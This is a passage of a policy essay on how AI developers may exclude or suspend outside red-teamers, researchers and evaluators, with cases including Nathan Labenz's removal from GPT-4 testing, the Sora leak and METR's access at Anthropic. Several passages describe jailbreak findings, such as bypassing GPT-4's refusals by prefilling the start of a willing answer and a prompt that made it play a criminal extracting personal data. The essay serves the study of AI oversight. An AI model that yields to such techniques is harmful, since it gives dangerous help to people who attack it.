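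These requests work best against an internal flag, because the person already knows which firm to ask. A contractor could ask both the vendor and the developer for any rehire status, recruiters' notes and messages that mention them. Information about who supplied and received the data may be more useful than the flag itself, since it could show that a vendor's warning originally came from the developer. Such requests can also force a platform to explain its decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give several drivers information about the automated decisions behind their deactivation.

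An empty reply to a request for personal data is weak evidence that a person was not blacklisted. A spoken warning may leave no record to disclose, an instruction about a whole group may not count as data about any one member, and UK law exempts confidential references from disclosure. If firms share a list, the person must first find out who holds it. Most of the construction workers could not have known to write to an office in Droitwich until the regulator had seized the index and invited people to ask whether they were on it.

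It helps to request the data early, while the person still has some papers to check the answer against. The Kenyan moderators alleged that after they went to court, Sama locked them out of its personnel system and their work email, cutting them off from their payslips and redundancy notices. Sama denied that payslips were inaccessible. A request alerts the firm that the person suspects something, but in the UK, destroying or hiding data to avoid disclosing it is a criminal offence.

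## Removing a red-teamer from a testing programme

A red-teamer's access to an unreleased model usually lasts weeks or months, and the developer then chooses who will test the next model. A developer that wants to remove a tester can do so openly during a test, or wait for the test to end and not invite them to another.

### How OpenAI chooses its testers

OpenAI used to recruit outside experts separately before each major release. In 2023 it set up the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside testers. OpenAI (2023) told applicants that they would work under a non-disclosure agreement, that it would pay them for time on projects, and that some might work as little as five hours a year. It also said that it would choose members for each project by fit, that it would emphasise "new perspectives" in later campaigns, and that members should not expect to test every model.

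OpenAI also runs narrower contests. It accepted applications for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) from April to June 2026. Testers looked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions it should refuse, and the first to succeed would win $25,000. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of "trusted bio red-teamers" and considered other applicants in batches. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had much the same terms.

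OpenAI published some selection criteria for its red-teaming network, including relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. It gave no grounds for removing a tester, and promised no reasons or appeal, in either that publication or the 2026 bounty's public terms. The agreements that testers sign may contain such rules. The bounty's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Read literally, that would include a message telling a tester that they had been removed.

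### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

The best-known removal, that of Nathan Labenz, predates both schemes. Labenz co-founded Waymark, an OpenAI customer that makes video adverts with AI. In late August 2022 OpenAI gave Waymark a preview of the model it later released as GPT-4. Labenz was so struck by it that he asked to join any safety review, and OpenAI added him to the red team.

Labenz dropped his other work and tested the model for two months, working 80 hours a week by his estimate. Most of the experts Murgia interviewed were paid, but Labenz writes in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that nobody at OpenAI mentioned payment to him, he never asked, and he took nothing. He counted about 30 participants, only half of them active. Murgia's figure of about 50 covers a six-month period, so both counts may be right.

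The first version Labenz tested would do whatever a user asked. When he played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named specific people. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, but Labenz could get around the refusals by writing the first few words of a willing answer and letting the model continue. OpenAI's staff at first told him they couldn't reproduce the problem.

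Labenz asked the staff whether OpenAI had set conditions for releasing the model, and how it planned to control stronger ones. They told him that this wasn't the final version and that they had a plan but couldn't discuss it. He thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release and was more worried about its successor. In an account on his own podcast, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours later replayed on its show, he recalls warning the staff that he felt he had to tell someone else, which they neither forbade nor approved.

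He then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who had heard only rumours about the model. They advised him not to go outside the company's chain of command, and put him in touch with a member of OpenAI's board. She had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it. Labenz urged her to try it and to find out whether the company's safety measures were keeping up. She thanked him and said she would look into it.

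Another red-teamer whom Labenz had consulted told OpenAI about their conversation. The staff running the programme called Labenz to a video meeting, told him they had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI, and ended his participation. The board member then wrote that she had spoken to the team, had learned he was "guilty of indiscretions", and would deal with the matter internally. According to Labenz, the team had told her he could not be trusted.

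All this comes from one participant, Labenz, who first published it in November 2023, about a year after the events and just after the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither OpenAI nor the board appears to have replied publicly. Labenz says that "indiscretions" was the board member's exact word, but he was not present when the team spoke to her, so the remark about trust is second-hand at best. He also concedes that his memory of their meeting may be distorted because he has recalled it so often. But he included details that count against him and praised OpenAI at length in the same account, so a grudge is an unlikely motive.

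### Was OpenAI entitled to remove him?

OpenAI had a respectable reason for removing Labenz. He had described an unreleased model to people outside the company, some of them influential in the field, when any credible summary of it would have interested competitors. A developer can't run a confidential test if each tester decides whom to tell. The red-teamer who reported him may also have been thinking about safety. Labenz believes this person feared that word of the model would speed up the race between developers.

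Labenz had also bent OpenAI's rule against running benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, by entering benchmark questions by hand instead of running them automatically. This helped him explain to his friends how capable the model was. His essay doesn't quote any confidentiality terms, so it is unclear whether he broke a written promise, but he could hardly have thought that OpenAI wanted him to discuss the model.

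Telling a board member about the company's own model is not a leak, because the board oversees the company. In August 2025, Labenz said in his introduction to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that OpenAI had dismissed him for going to the board. But by his own earlier account, staff told him in 2022 that it was because he had talked to outsiders.

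Labenz's account of the video meeting somewhat supports the staff's version, because he recalls mentioning the board member only after they had told him he was out. But they may already have known he had approached the board. Labenz thinks they had been warned by his fellow red-teamer that he was considering some kind of escalation, and the board member may have started asking questions by then. It would help to know how OpenAI treated testers who talked to friends but never approached the board, but no such case is public.

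The warning to the board member may have done more damage than the removal. Labenz was near the end of his two months, so he probably lost little testing time. But he had offered her his reports, and after she spoke to the team he heard nothing more about her inquiries. She had to judge whether his criticism was worth pursuing, and she took advice about him from the people he was criticising, who had a stake in her decision even if they sincerely distrusted him.

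Labenz doesn't seem to have had a permitted way to reach the board. The staff did not offer him anyone more senior, and he needed an introduction to a director. He could have asked the staff to forward a letter, but he would have been relying on them to pass on a complaint about their own programme. He could instead have asked his friends for an introduction without describing the model, which would have left OpenAI with a much weaker case against him. But he also wanted advice on whether his worries were justified, and that is hard to get without explaining them.

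Testers have a few more options now. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns after a row in 2024 over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin nonprofit, runs a service that helps insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without sharing confidential information. Labenz, who has donated to the group, said he would have loved such support in 2022. He could have used it instead of talking to friends, which OpenAI objected to. These options do not settle whether the law would protect an unpaid tester who did reach the board.

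The closest thing to a response from OpenAI is a private reply that Labenz reports. After his removal, he wrote to the team that showing people such a model without telling them anything about the plans for it could radicalise some of them. The team replied that they had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently.

### Labenz's change of mind, and his silence

Labenz's opinion of OpenAI soon improved. Weeks after his removal, the company launched ChatGPT using GPT-3.5, a weaker model, and its safeguards held up far better against his old test prompts. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was trying out its safety methods on a less capable system first. He was also reassured when Altman spoke publicly about the risk of human extinction, and when OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI. (In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the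 team responsible for that research.) By late 2023, he had concluded that he had seen only a small part of the company's safety work.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have blacklisted him. It continued to feature Waymark on its website, and when he volunteered to advise recipients of an OpenAI grant programme, it introduced him to one of them.

During the test, Labenz wrote a prompt that told the model to act as a criminal and trick someone into revealing personal information. It worked on every version of GPT-4 until the one OpenAI released in November 2023. Labenz reported this to OpenAI after each update but kept it from the public for a year, partly to avoid advertising a criminal use and partly because he worried about damaging his continuing relationship with the company. In the podcast account that 80,000 Hours replayed, he said that he had already experienced "a little bit of tit for tat"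 from OpenAI and didn't have much appetite for more.

The removal may therefore have helped keep a known flaw out of public view, although his other reason might have been enough by itself. He also left out the removal when he described his red-team work in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, two weeks after GPT-4's release. He later explained that the moment had never seemed right and that the story would have come across as an attack on OpenAI.

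### The artists who leaked Sora

On 26 November 2024 a group of artists gave the public access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, through a page on Hugging Face. About 300 artists had free early access, and around 20 of them took part in the leak, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. In the open letter *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that artists were testing the product without pay and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They thought the programme was more about publicity than criticism.

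OpenAI shut off access after about three hours, by which time users had made 217 videos. All the artists lost access, including the large majority who had not protested. A spokesperson said the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this" (Goldman, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, 2024). The spokesperson added that taking part was voluntary and that OpenAI would keep supporting the artists through grants and events.

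The protesters had expected to lose their places. Elwes (2024) writes in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* that they chose to forfeit their access to Sora and to any future OpenAI initiative. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any penalty against them individually. It released Sora to paying subscribers on 9 December, so testers who had not protested went without it for less than two weeks. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would scrap the app (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, 2026), so there will probably be no further Sora testing to show whether the protesters were still welcome.

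This is a weak case of retaliation. The artists protested by giving strangers access to a confidential product, and OpenAI had to close that access to stop the leak, regardless of what it thought of their letter. The case would be more revealing if they had published the letter without sharing their logins, though even that might have broken the rules. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024) describes André Allen Anjos, a musician in the programme who did not join the protest. He said that most of the artists were excited to be involved, but that a non-disclosure agreement limited what he could say.

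Labenz was far more discreet than the artists. He warned the staff that he might take his concerns further, spoke privately to a few people, and published nothing. OpenAI's response to him was also more personal, since it removed only him and someone there told a board member about his conduct. The Sora dispute was in the news within hours, but hardly anyone knew about Labenz's case for a year.

### The invitation that never comes

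OpenAI could have removed Labenz without calling him to a meeting. His two months were nearly over, so the staff could have let his access lapse and left him out of the next round. He would probably have assumed that the test had finished. The public knows the reason OpenAI gave for removing him only because its staff told him, and a more cautious company might have said nothing.

When a developer selects a new group of testers, someone lists the people to invite and doesn't need to write anything about those left out. They may leave a tester out without having decided to punish them. For example, a manager who remembers a tester as difficult might just think of other names first.

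There is also an unusually strong innocent explanation for not inviting a tester back. OpenAI says it wants new perspectives, which is sensible for a red team because people who have already attacked one model may try the same things on the next. But that aim also gives the company a reason to drop any previous tester. One missing invitation therefore proves little unless we know how often OpenAI invites comparable testers back, and its public terms don't include that figure.

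Testers have difficulty finding out whether they have been removed. Developers often test unreleased models in secret, so a former tester may not know that a new round has started. Sama's former moderators could compare the rejections they received from Majorel, but red-teamers who have signed an agreement covering all communications may not be free to tell one another who has been invited. Some red-teamers work only a few hours a year, so the lost fees would rarely justify hiring a lawyer to investigate.

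An open application process should leave a clearer record of exclusion, because applicants can be refused, but a developer can also leave an application pending. OpenAI told applicants to the GPT-5.5 bounty that if they missed the first cohort, it might still accept them in a later one, and that they didn't need to reapply. An unwanted applicant could therefore wait until the programme closed without ever receiving a refusal.

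## Suspending a researcher's account or API access

Researchers can test a released model without an invitation, but they need an account, and the developer can close it. Closing an account takes much less effort than ending a contract, and software can do it without a manager's involvement. A researcher who loses access soon after publishing an embarrassing finding may have been punished for it or may have tripped an automatic filter, and the notice could look the same in both cases.

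### From the usage policy to the appeal

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Breaking it breaches the terms of service, which allow the developer to close the account. This creates a problem for safety researchers, because testing a safeguard means trying to provoke behaviour the policy forbids, for example by asking a model to write hate speech. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibited jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, without the company's prior authorisation. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) criticises the fact that researchers may not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

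Enforcement often begins with a classifier, a program that checks requests for signs of misuse. It can also begin with a report from another user, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). A classifier may detect a dangerous request but provides little information about why someone made it. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI said that both human reviewers and automated systems enforced its rules for GPT-4, and that violations could lead to warnings, suspensions and bans. Outsiders rarely learn whether a person reviewed an account before the company closed it.

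A developer can also restrict a user's access without suspending it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, describes this in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If a classifier flags a request to one of the newest models as related to cybersecurity, the tool reruns it on an older model, Opus 4.8, and keeps using that model until the user switches back. Researchers who missed the change would attribute the older model's answers to the newer one.

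A suspension notice may give only a broad category of violation. If it doesn't identify the prompts at issue, the researcher has to guess what to defend in an appeal. Meanwhile, they may lose prepaid credits and saved conversations. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, one user said they had lost more than two years of work and research along with API credits, and were still locked out after OpenAI admitted its mistake. Nobody has verified these claims.

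The harm to research can outlast the suspension. Other people can still repeat a published test from their own accounts, but the original team can't check a disputed result or find out whether the developer has fixed the flaw. If an appeal takes months, the developer may have withdrawn the version the team was studying.

### Accident or reprisal?

In October 2026 a security researcher known as @log4j published an analysis of the software in a Samsung television. Two days later OpenAI deactivated the researcher's account for "cyber abuse", and the researcher lost about $500 of credit, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). The researcher had used OpenAI's tools for the analysis but denied ever using them to build attacks. After 11 days OpenAI restored the account, apologised, and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" it.

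*'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) collects reports of similar trouble from other people who were taking apart their own devices. According to VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), the first bans of users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, came to light on 12 October, and two weeks later an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental". Users of Anthropic's tool reported refusals but no bans.

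The television case shows why timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation. The researcher had exposed the workings of Samsung's product, so OpenAI had no obvious motive for a reprisal. If the same post had described a flaw in ChatGPT, a ban two days later would have looked like clear retaliation, even though the same filter could have caused it. The case also attracted a lot of attention online, which may have helped the appeal. A less prominent researcher might have waited longer.

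Mistakes of this kind are common, judging by Anthropic's published counts of banned accounts. Anthropic reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). An update published in January 2026 covers the months in between (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
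|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

The last column is approximate, since Anthropic may decide an appeal in a later period than the one in which it arrived. The periods also may not be fully comparable, because in the first report Anthropic mentioned only breaches of policies such as its usage policy, while in later ones it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Even so, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, so almost any single suspension could plausibly be an accident. The company does not say how many of the banned users were researchers.

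A developer could easily hide a deliberate reprisal among these numbers. Longpre and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, which may help researchers but also lets the company choose whom to punish. If a hundred researchers broke the same rule and a developer suspended only the one who had embarrassed it, the developer could truthfully cite the breach, and only a comparison with the other ninety-nine would reveal the selection.

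The developer holds most of the records that could establish whether a suspension was retaliation. Its logs should show whether a classifier or a member of staff first flagged the account, whether that happened before or after the researcher's criticism appeared, and what happened to other accounts that sent similar requests. A colleague could send the same prompts from another account, but would risk losing that account too, and if it stayed open, the reason might be luck or a change in the classifier.

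### Seven companies' policies in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. They argued that the rules and their enforcement discouraged public-interest research, even if nobody at the companies intended that. The table gives their main findings on enforcement and legal protection.

| Company | Legal protection for good-faith research | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users some justification | Had an appeals process |
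|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None found | No | In part | None found |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | None found |
| Inflection | None found | No | In part | Yes |
| Meta | Security only, at its sole discretion | No | No | None found |
| Midjourney | None found | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allowed stress testing, without an explicit legal promise | No | No | None found |

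No company offered all three of reasons for suspensions, an appeals process and protection from legal action. OpenAI came closest to offering legal protection, but only because it had widened its terms to include "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper. The paper found no appeals process at Google or Anthropic, although Anthropic clearly has one now.

The authors also drew on their own experience and on conversations with colleagues. They knew of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work, and said Midjourney suspended the most. They withheld most details to protect anonymity, so outsiders cannot check whether those suspensions were accidents. They also admitted that they had heard only from people who chose to do safety research, which would leave out anyone the rules had scared off entirely.

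Researchers said they protected themselves by waiting to see what happened to the first person to try a method, picking tamer tests, or sharing serious findings only with close contacts. Such caution reduces what the public learns, though it isn't retaliation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) accused companies of "implicitly threatening to ban" people who demonstrate safety flaws.

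The paper names only one person who was suspended, Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had shown that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of copyrighted material, which they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's access without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

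Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over this kind of research, according to Longpre and colleagues. The terms warned that if a user knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost Midjourney money, it would "come find You" to collect. The change makes an accidental suspension less likely, because an automatic filter can suspend an account but can't change the terms. But Midjourney could argue that it had every right to stop Southen from generating infringing images, and that anyone who returns after a ban can expect another one. Southen could only demonstrate the copying by producing copies, so the research itself breached the terms. The case is stronger evidence of retaliation than the television ban, but it is not proof without Midjourney's records.

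In March 2024 the authors released an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research from lawsuits and account suspensions. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* repeated the charge about implicit bans in June 2025 and supported a safe harbor for outside researchers. Stanford HAI had said in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but its statement summarized the same seven-company review and was written by several of the same people, so it adds little to the original finding.

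### What developers promise now

Developers now offer more ways to report a flaw, but they have made much less progress on public promises to keep researchers' accounts open. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of invited red-teamers and a separate application route for researchers interested in safety and misuse. OpenAI also invites outsiders to report security vulnerabilities under the rules of its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. These programmes allow selected people to do selected work, but they are much less help to a researcher who chooses the subject and wants to publish the findings.

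Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy covers people who test its systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability. CyberScoop reports that they must do only what is needed to prove the flaw exists, and must not reveal it to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. This is a normal request in computer security, where early publication can help attackers, but it gives the company some control over when a critic speaks.

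Anthropic also provides an email address where any user can report jailbreaks and other safety problems, but it says the reporting channels in its anti-retaliation policy are for employees. Outside researchers who report a flaw therefore have no equivalent public promise that they won't lose their accounts for doing so.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, published standard terms that its customers can adopt for AI research. Adopters promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers whom a third party sues (HackerOne, 2026). An exemption would help a suspended researcher argue that the suspension was unjustified, because the company would already have authorised the work. But the announcement contains no promise to keep or restore an account. HackerOne also names Anthropic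 as a customer but does not say that it has adopted the new terms.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

The clearest parallel is from social media, where Facebook suspended researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, a project studying political advertising on the platform. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in called Ad Observer, which sent the researchers the ads each volunteer saw, with Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the team stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who led the work, and of others connected with it. Edelson said this happened hours after she told the company that the team was studying misinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

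Facebook defended the decision on privacy grounds, saying the plug-in collected information about people who had never installed it or agreed to take part, including usernames and links to profiles. It also said it was following the privacy programme it ran under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Facebook had paid a $5 billion penalty over privacy in 2019, so it had good reason to be nervous about outsiders collecting data. The researchers answered that the names belonged to advertisers, whose ads were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the plug-in's code and said the plug-in did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

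Two days after the suspensions, Samuel Levine, acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejecting the part of the company's argument that concerned the FTC's order. Levine noted that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that Facebook had since acknowledged this. He declined to settle the company's dispute with the researchers, but said he hoped Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

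Facebook's penalty also does not fully fit its explanation. The plug-in ran in the volunteers' browsers, so disabling the researchers' accounts did not by itself stop the collection that Facebook objected to. It also cut them off from Facebook's official archive of political ads, where there was no such privacy complaint. Facebook could reply that it was penalising the team for ignoring its warnings for months, which would explain the breadth of the suspension but is a different argument from protecting people's data.

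Outsiders could assess this case because Facebook had sent warnings, announced the suspension and published its reasons, and because the regulator it cited could respond. An AI researcher who receives a short automated notice has much less information. Longpre and colleagues add that AI developers have more control than social media companies, because people need an account to use most leading models and the models' answers are not public. An AI developer would also be more likely to cite the danger of misuse than privacy, and there may be no regulator able to contradict it.

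### How a technical safe harbor would work

One of the two promises Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make was a legal safe harbor, under which a developer would not sue over good-faith research done within stated rules. In the United States, it would not bring claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which concerns unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright provision against bypassing technical protections. The promise would not protect researchers from criminal liability, and the company could not be the only judge of good faith.

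Under a technical safe harbor, a developer would promise not to penalise a researcher's account. This matters even if the developer never threatens to sue, because suspending the account can end the study. Evaluation organisations can ask for similar terms in a contract, but most account holders have to accept the standard terms, and whistleblower laws may not cover them.

Before starting, researchers would register their project with their names, institution and API key, the sensitive topics they planned to test and a timetable. They would promise to test only the agreed systems, respect privacy, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly. They would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days from the report.

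If the developer's systems flagged a registered account, its staff would first check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, whether the flagged requests matched the planned work, and whether there was any sign of a broken disclosure rule. If the developer still had concerns, it could suspend the account, but it would have to contact the institution and explain why. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would apply published criteria and decide within about 30 days. If the work turned out to be in good faith, the developer would restore the account.

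In another version of the proposal, the developer would let universities or nonprofits choose the researchers. Each institution would receive its own API keys, decide who could use them, and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's data. Because a developer might choose only friendly partners, the proposal suggests that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, help to select them.

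The registration scheme would have done little for Southen, because an independent artist has no recognised institution to vouch for them and the company may suspend anyone who hasn't registered. Through registration, a developer also learns in advance who is investigating it and what they hope to find. But registration removes some of the ambiguity about the motive for a suspension. If a company suspended a registered project for doing what the registration described, it would struggle to blame a classifier, at least once its staff had reviewed the file.

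### Would attackers pose as researchers?

The main objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would call themselves researchers to keep their accounts. Developers already face users whose purpose they can't establish. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes people who hid where they were and what they were working on. Anthropic cut off their access without knowing whether they meant to make a dangerous pathogen, and few people would want a safe harbor to prevent that.

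Those users probably could not have claimed protection, because they concealed facts that a researcher would have to disclose when registering. Independent vetting would make a false identity harder to maintain, because a university would have to confirm that the person worked there and accept responsibility for their conduct. Under the paper's proposal, protection also depends on what the researcher actually did. Someone who registered a study of political bias and then asked for help with malware would lose protection as soon as a reviewer compared the requests with the registered study.

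According to a summary that several of the same people wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the current rules discourage honest researchers from studying weaknesses that attackers exploit anyway. An academic who publishes under their own name has more to lose from a suspension than a criminal, who may open another account under a false name.

These replies are convincing for research on bias, copyright or hate speech, where one more bad answer shown to a researcher does little damage. They are weaker for biological weapons. A qualified scientist with a university post might still have bad intentions, and reviewing the account afterwards would not take back a dangerous answer. For such topics a developer could reasonably insist on approving people individually, as OpenAI does with the vetted testers in its biology bounties, and keep the broader safe harbor for everything else. Longpre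 and colleagues wanted more evidence on how the benefits of wider testing compare with the risk of misuse. Developers could provide some of it by recording the reason for each successful appeal, which would show how many of the bans they overturned had interrupted genuine research.

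## Leaving an evaluation organisation out of the next release

Only the developer can let an evaluation organisation examine a model before its release or look inside the company that trained it. Once a model is on sale, a researcher who has lost an account can ask a colleague to rerun a test, but an evaluation organisation refused this earlier or internal access has no similar alternative. Developers usually grant such access for one model or one project at a time, so they can drop a critical evaluator by giving the next job to someone else.

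### Why evaluators need the next invitation

Even governments depend on developers' cooperation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) praises OpenAI and other companies for allowing the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and private evaluators to test models before release. But when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK institute had not been able to test the final version of the model's safeguards properly, and the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked. This shows that a developer can release a model whether or not an evaluator has finished, though it isn't evidence of a reprisal.

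Outsiders seldom see the contracts behind this access. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each assessor, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers of a published evaluation often can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. The paper recommends standard terms of engagement, to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and new payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Without such changes, a developer may not need to threaten an assessor, because the assessor's staff can work out that they might lose the next contract if they write a harsh report.

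OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts with evaluators. One requires the evaluator to get written approval before publishing anything. The excerpts also class the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator dropped under such a contract might not be free to tell anyone what its terms were for being dropped. Another excerpt lifts most of the confidentiality after two years, when few people would still be using the model.

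Evaluators who accept payment also depend on the developer for income. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in cash or credits, which some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. This rule protects the fee for the current job but not future contracts. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally charges market rates and refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. This closes off one route for influence, but Apollo still loses income if a client stops hiring it.

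An evaluator that the developer doesn't pay can still lose standing if it is left out of a release. In November 2026 METR published a report about how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The report relied on unusually deep access, and METR could not have written it from outside the company. People in the field responded by calling for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator without such access has less to tell regulators and donors, and probably finds it harder to recruit.

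### What a critical report might cost

A small model can illustrate the pressure. Its numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that access to each release is worth an amount A to an evaluator, counting fees, influence and reputation together. The evaluator values each future release at a fraction d of the one before it, because the future is uncertain. The next release is then worth dA today, the one after that d²A, and so on. All future releases together are worth:

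dA + d²A + d³A + … = dA / (1 − d)

If publishing a critical report carries a probability p of permanent exclusion, the expected cost of publishing is:

p · d · A / (1 − d)

With d = 0.8, all future releases are together worth 4A. A one-in-four chance of losing them (p = 0.25) is an expected loss of A, the value of one release. A purely self-interested evaluator would publish the criticism only if it gained more than A by doing so.

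The loss depends heavily on how far ahead the evaluator looks. With the same p, it is 0.25A if d is 0.5 and 2.25A if d is 0.9. An organisation that expects to do this work for many years is therefore under far more pressure than one that takes a single job, although the long-term specialist is also likely to be the better evaluator.

In this model, an evaluator also has a reason to soften a report without suppressing it. At d = 0.8, each percentage point of risk adds 0.04A to the evaluator's expected loss. If a gentler summary reduced p from 25% to 15%, the evaluator would reduce that loss by 0.4A, perhaps without writing anything false.

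Permanent exclusion is a harsh assumption. If the developer leaves the evaluator out of only the next release, the expected loss falls to p · d · A, or 0.2A with the original numbers. The formula also leaves out the risk of exclusion after a favourable report. A developer that rotates its evaluators might drop one that reported favourably, so p should measure only the extra risk from criticism.

The model leaves out the harm to a developer's reputation if people see it exclude a critic. That harm should make exclusion less likely, especially for a well-known evaluator whose absence journalists would notice. The model also leaves out the rewards for candour. An evaluator that never criticises anyone will lose credibility, which makes its access less valuable to both it and the developer. Other developers might hire an evaluator that a rival has dropped, or might avoid it as troublesome, so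 their reactions could reduce or increase the evaluator's loss.

An evaluator also can't look up p and has to guess it from a few cases and from rumour. An exaggerated fear has the same effect on the evaluator's report as an accurate one, so a developer that has never punished anybody could still receive softened reports.

### Anthropic's access for METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work and that METR would publish the results. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, where they use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR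 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the report's findings depended on the missing material. METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

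Anthropic's reason is plausible, since the report concerned methods that competitors would want to copy. But when most of the best evidence is redacted, readers have to trust METR's judgement, and they couldn't easily tell if METR had softened a conclusion to keep its access. Heavy redaction therefore makes it more important that an evaluator doesn't have to fear retaliation from the developer.

The harshest criticism of the arrangement came before Anthropic announced the details. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

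Gyges is right about the comparison with banks. A supervisor's access to a bank rests on law, and the bank can't end it because the supervisor wrote a critical report. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, METR would have no regulator's powers to regain access. METR can still act as a check, because an evaluator without formal authority can publish, and METR's November report evidently worried people.

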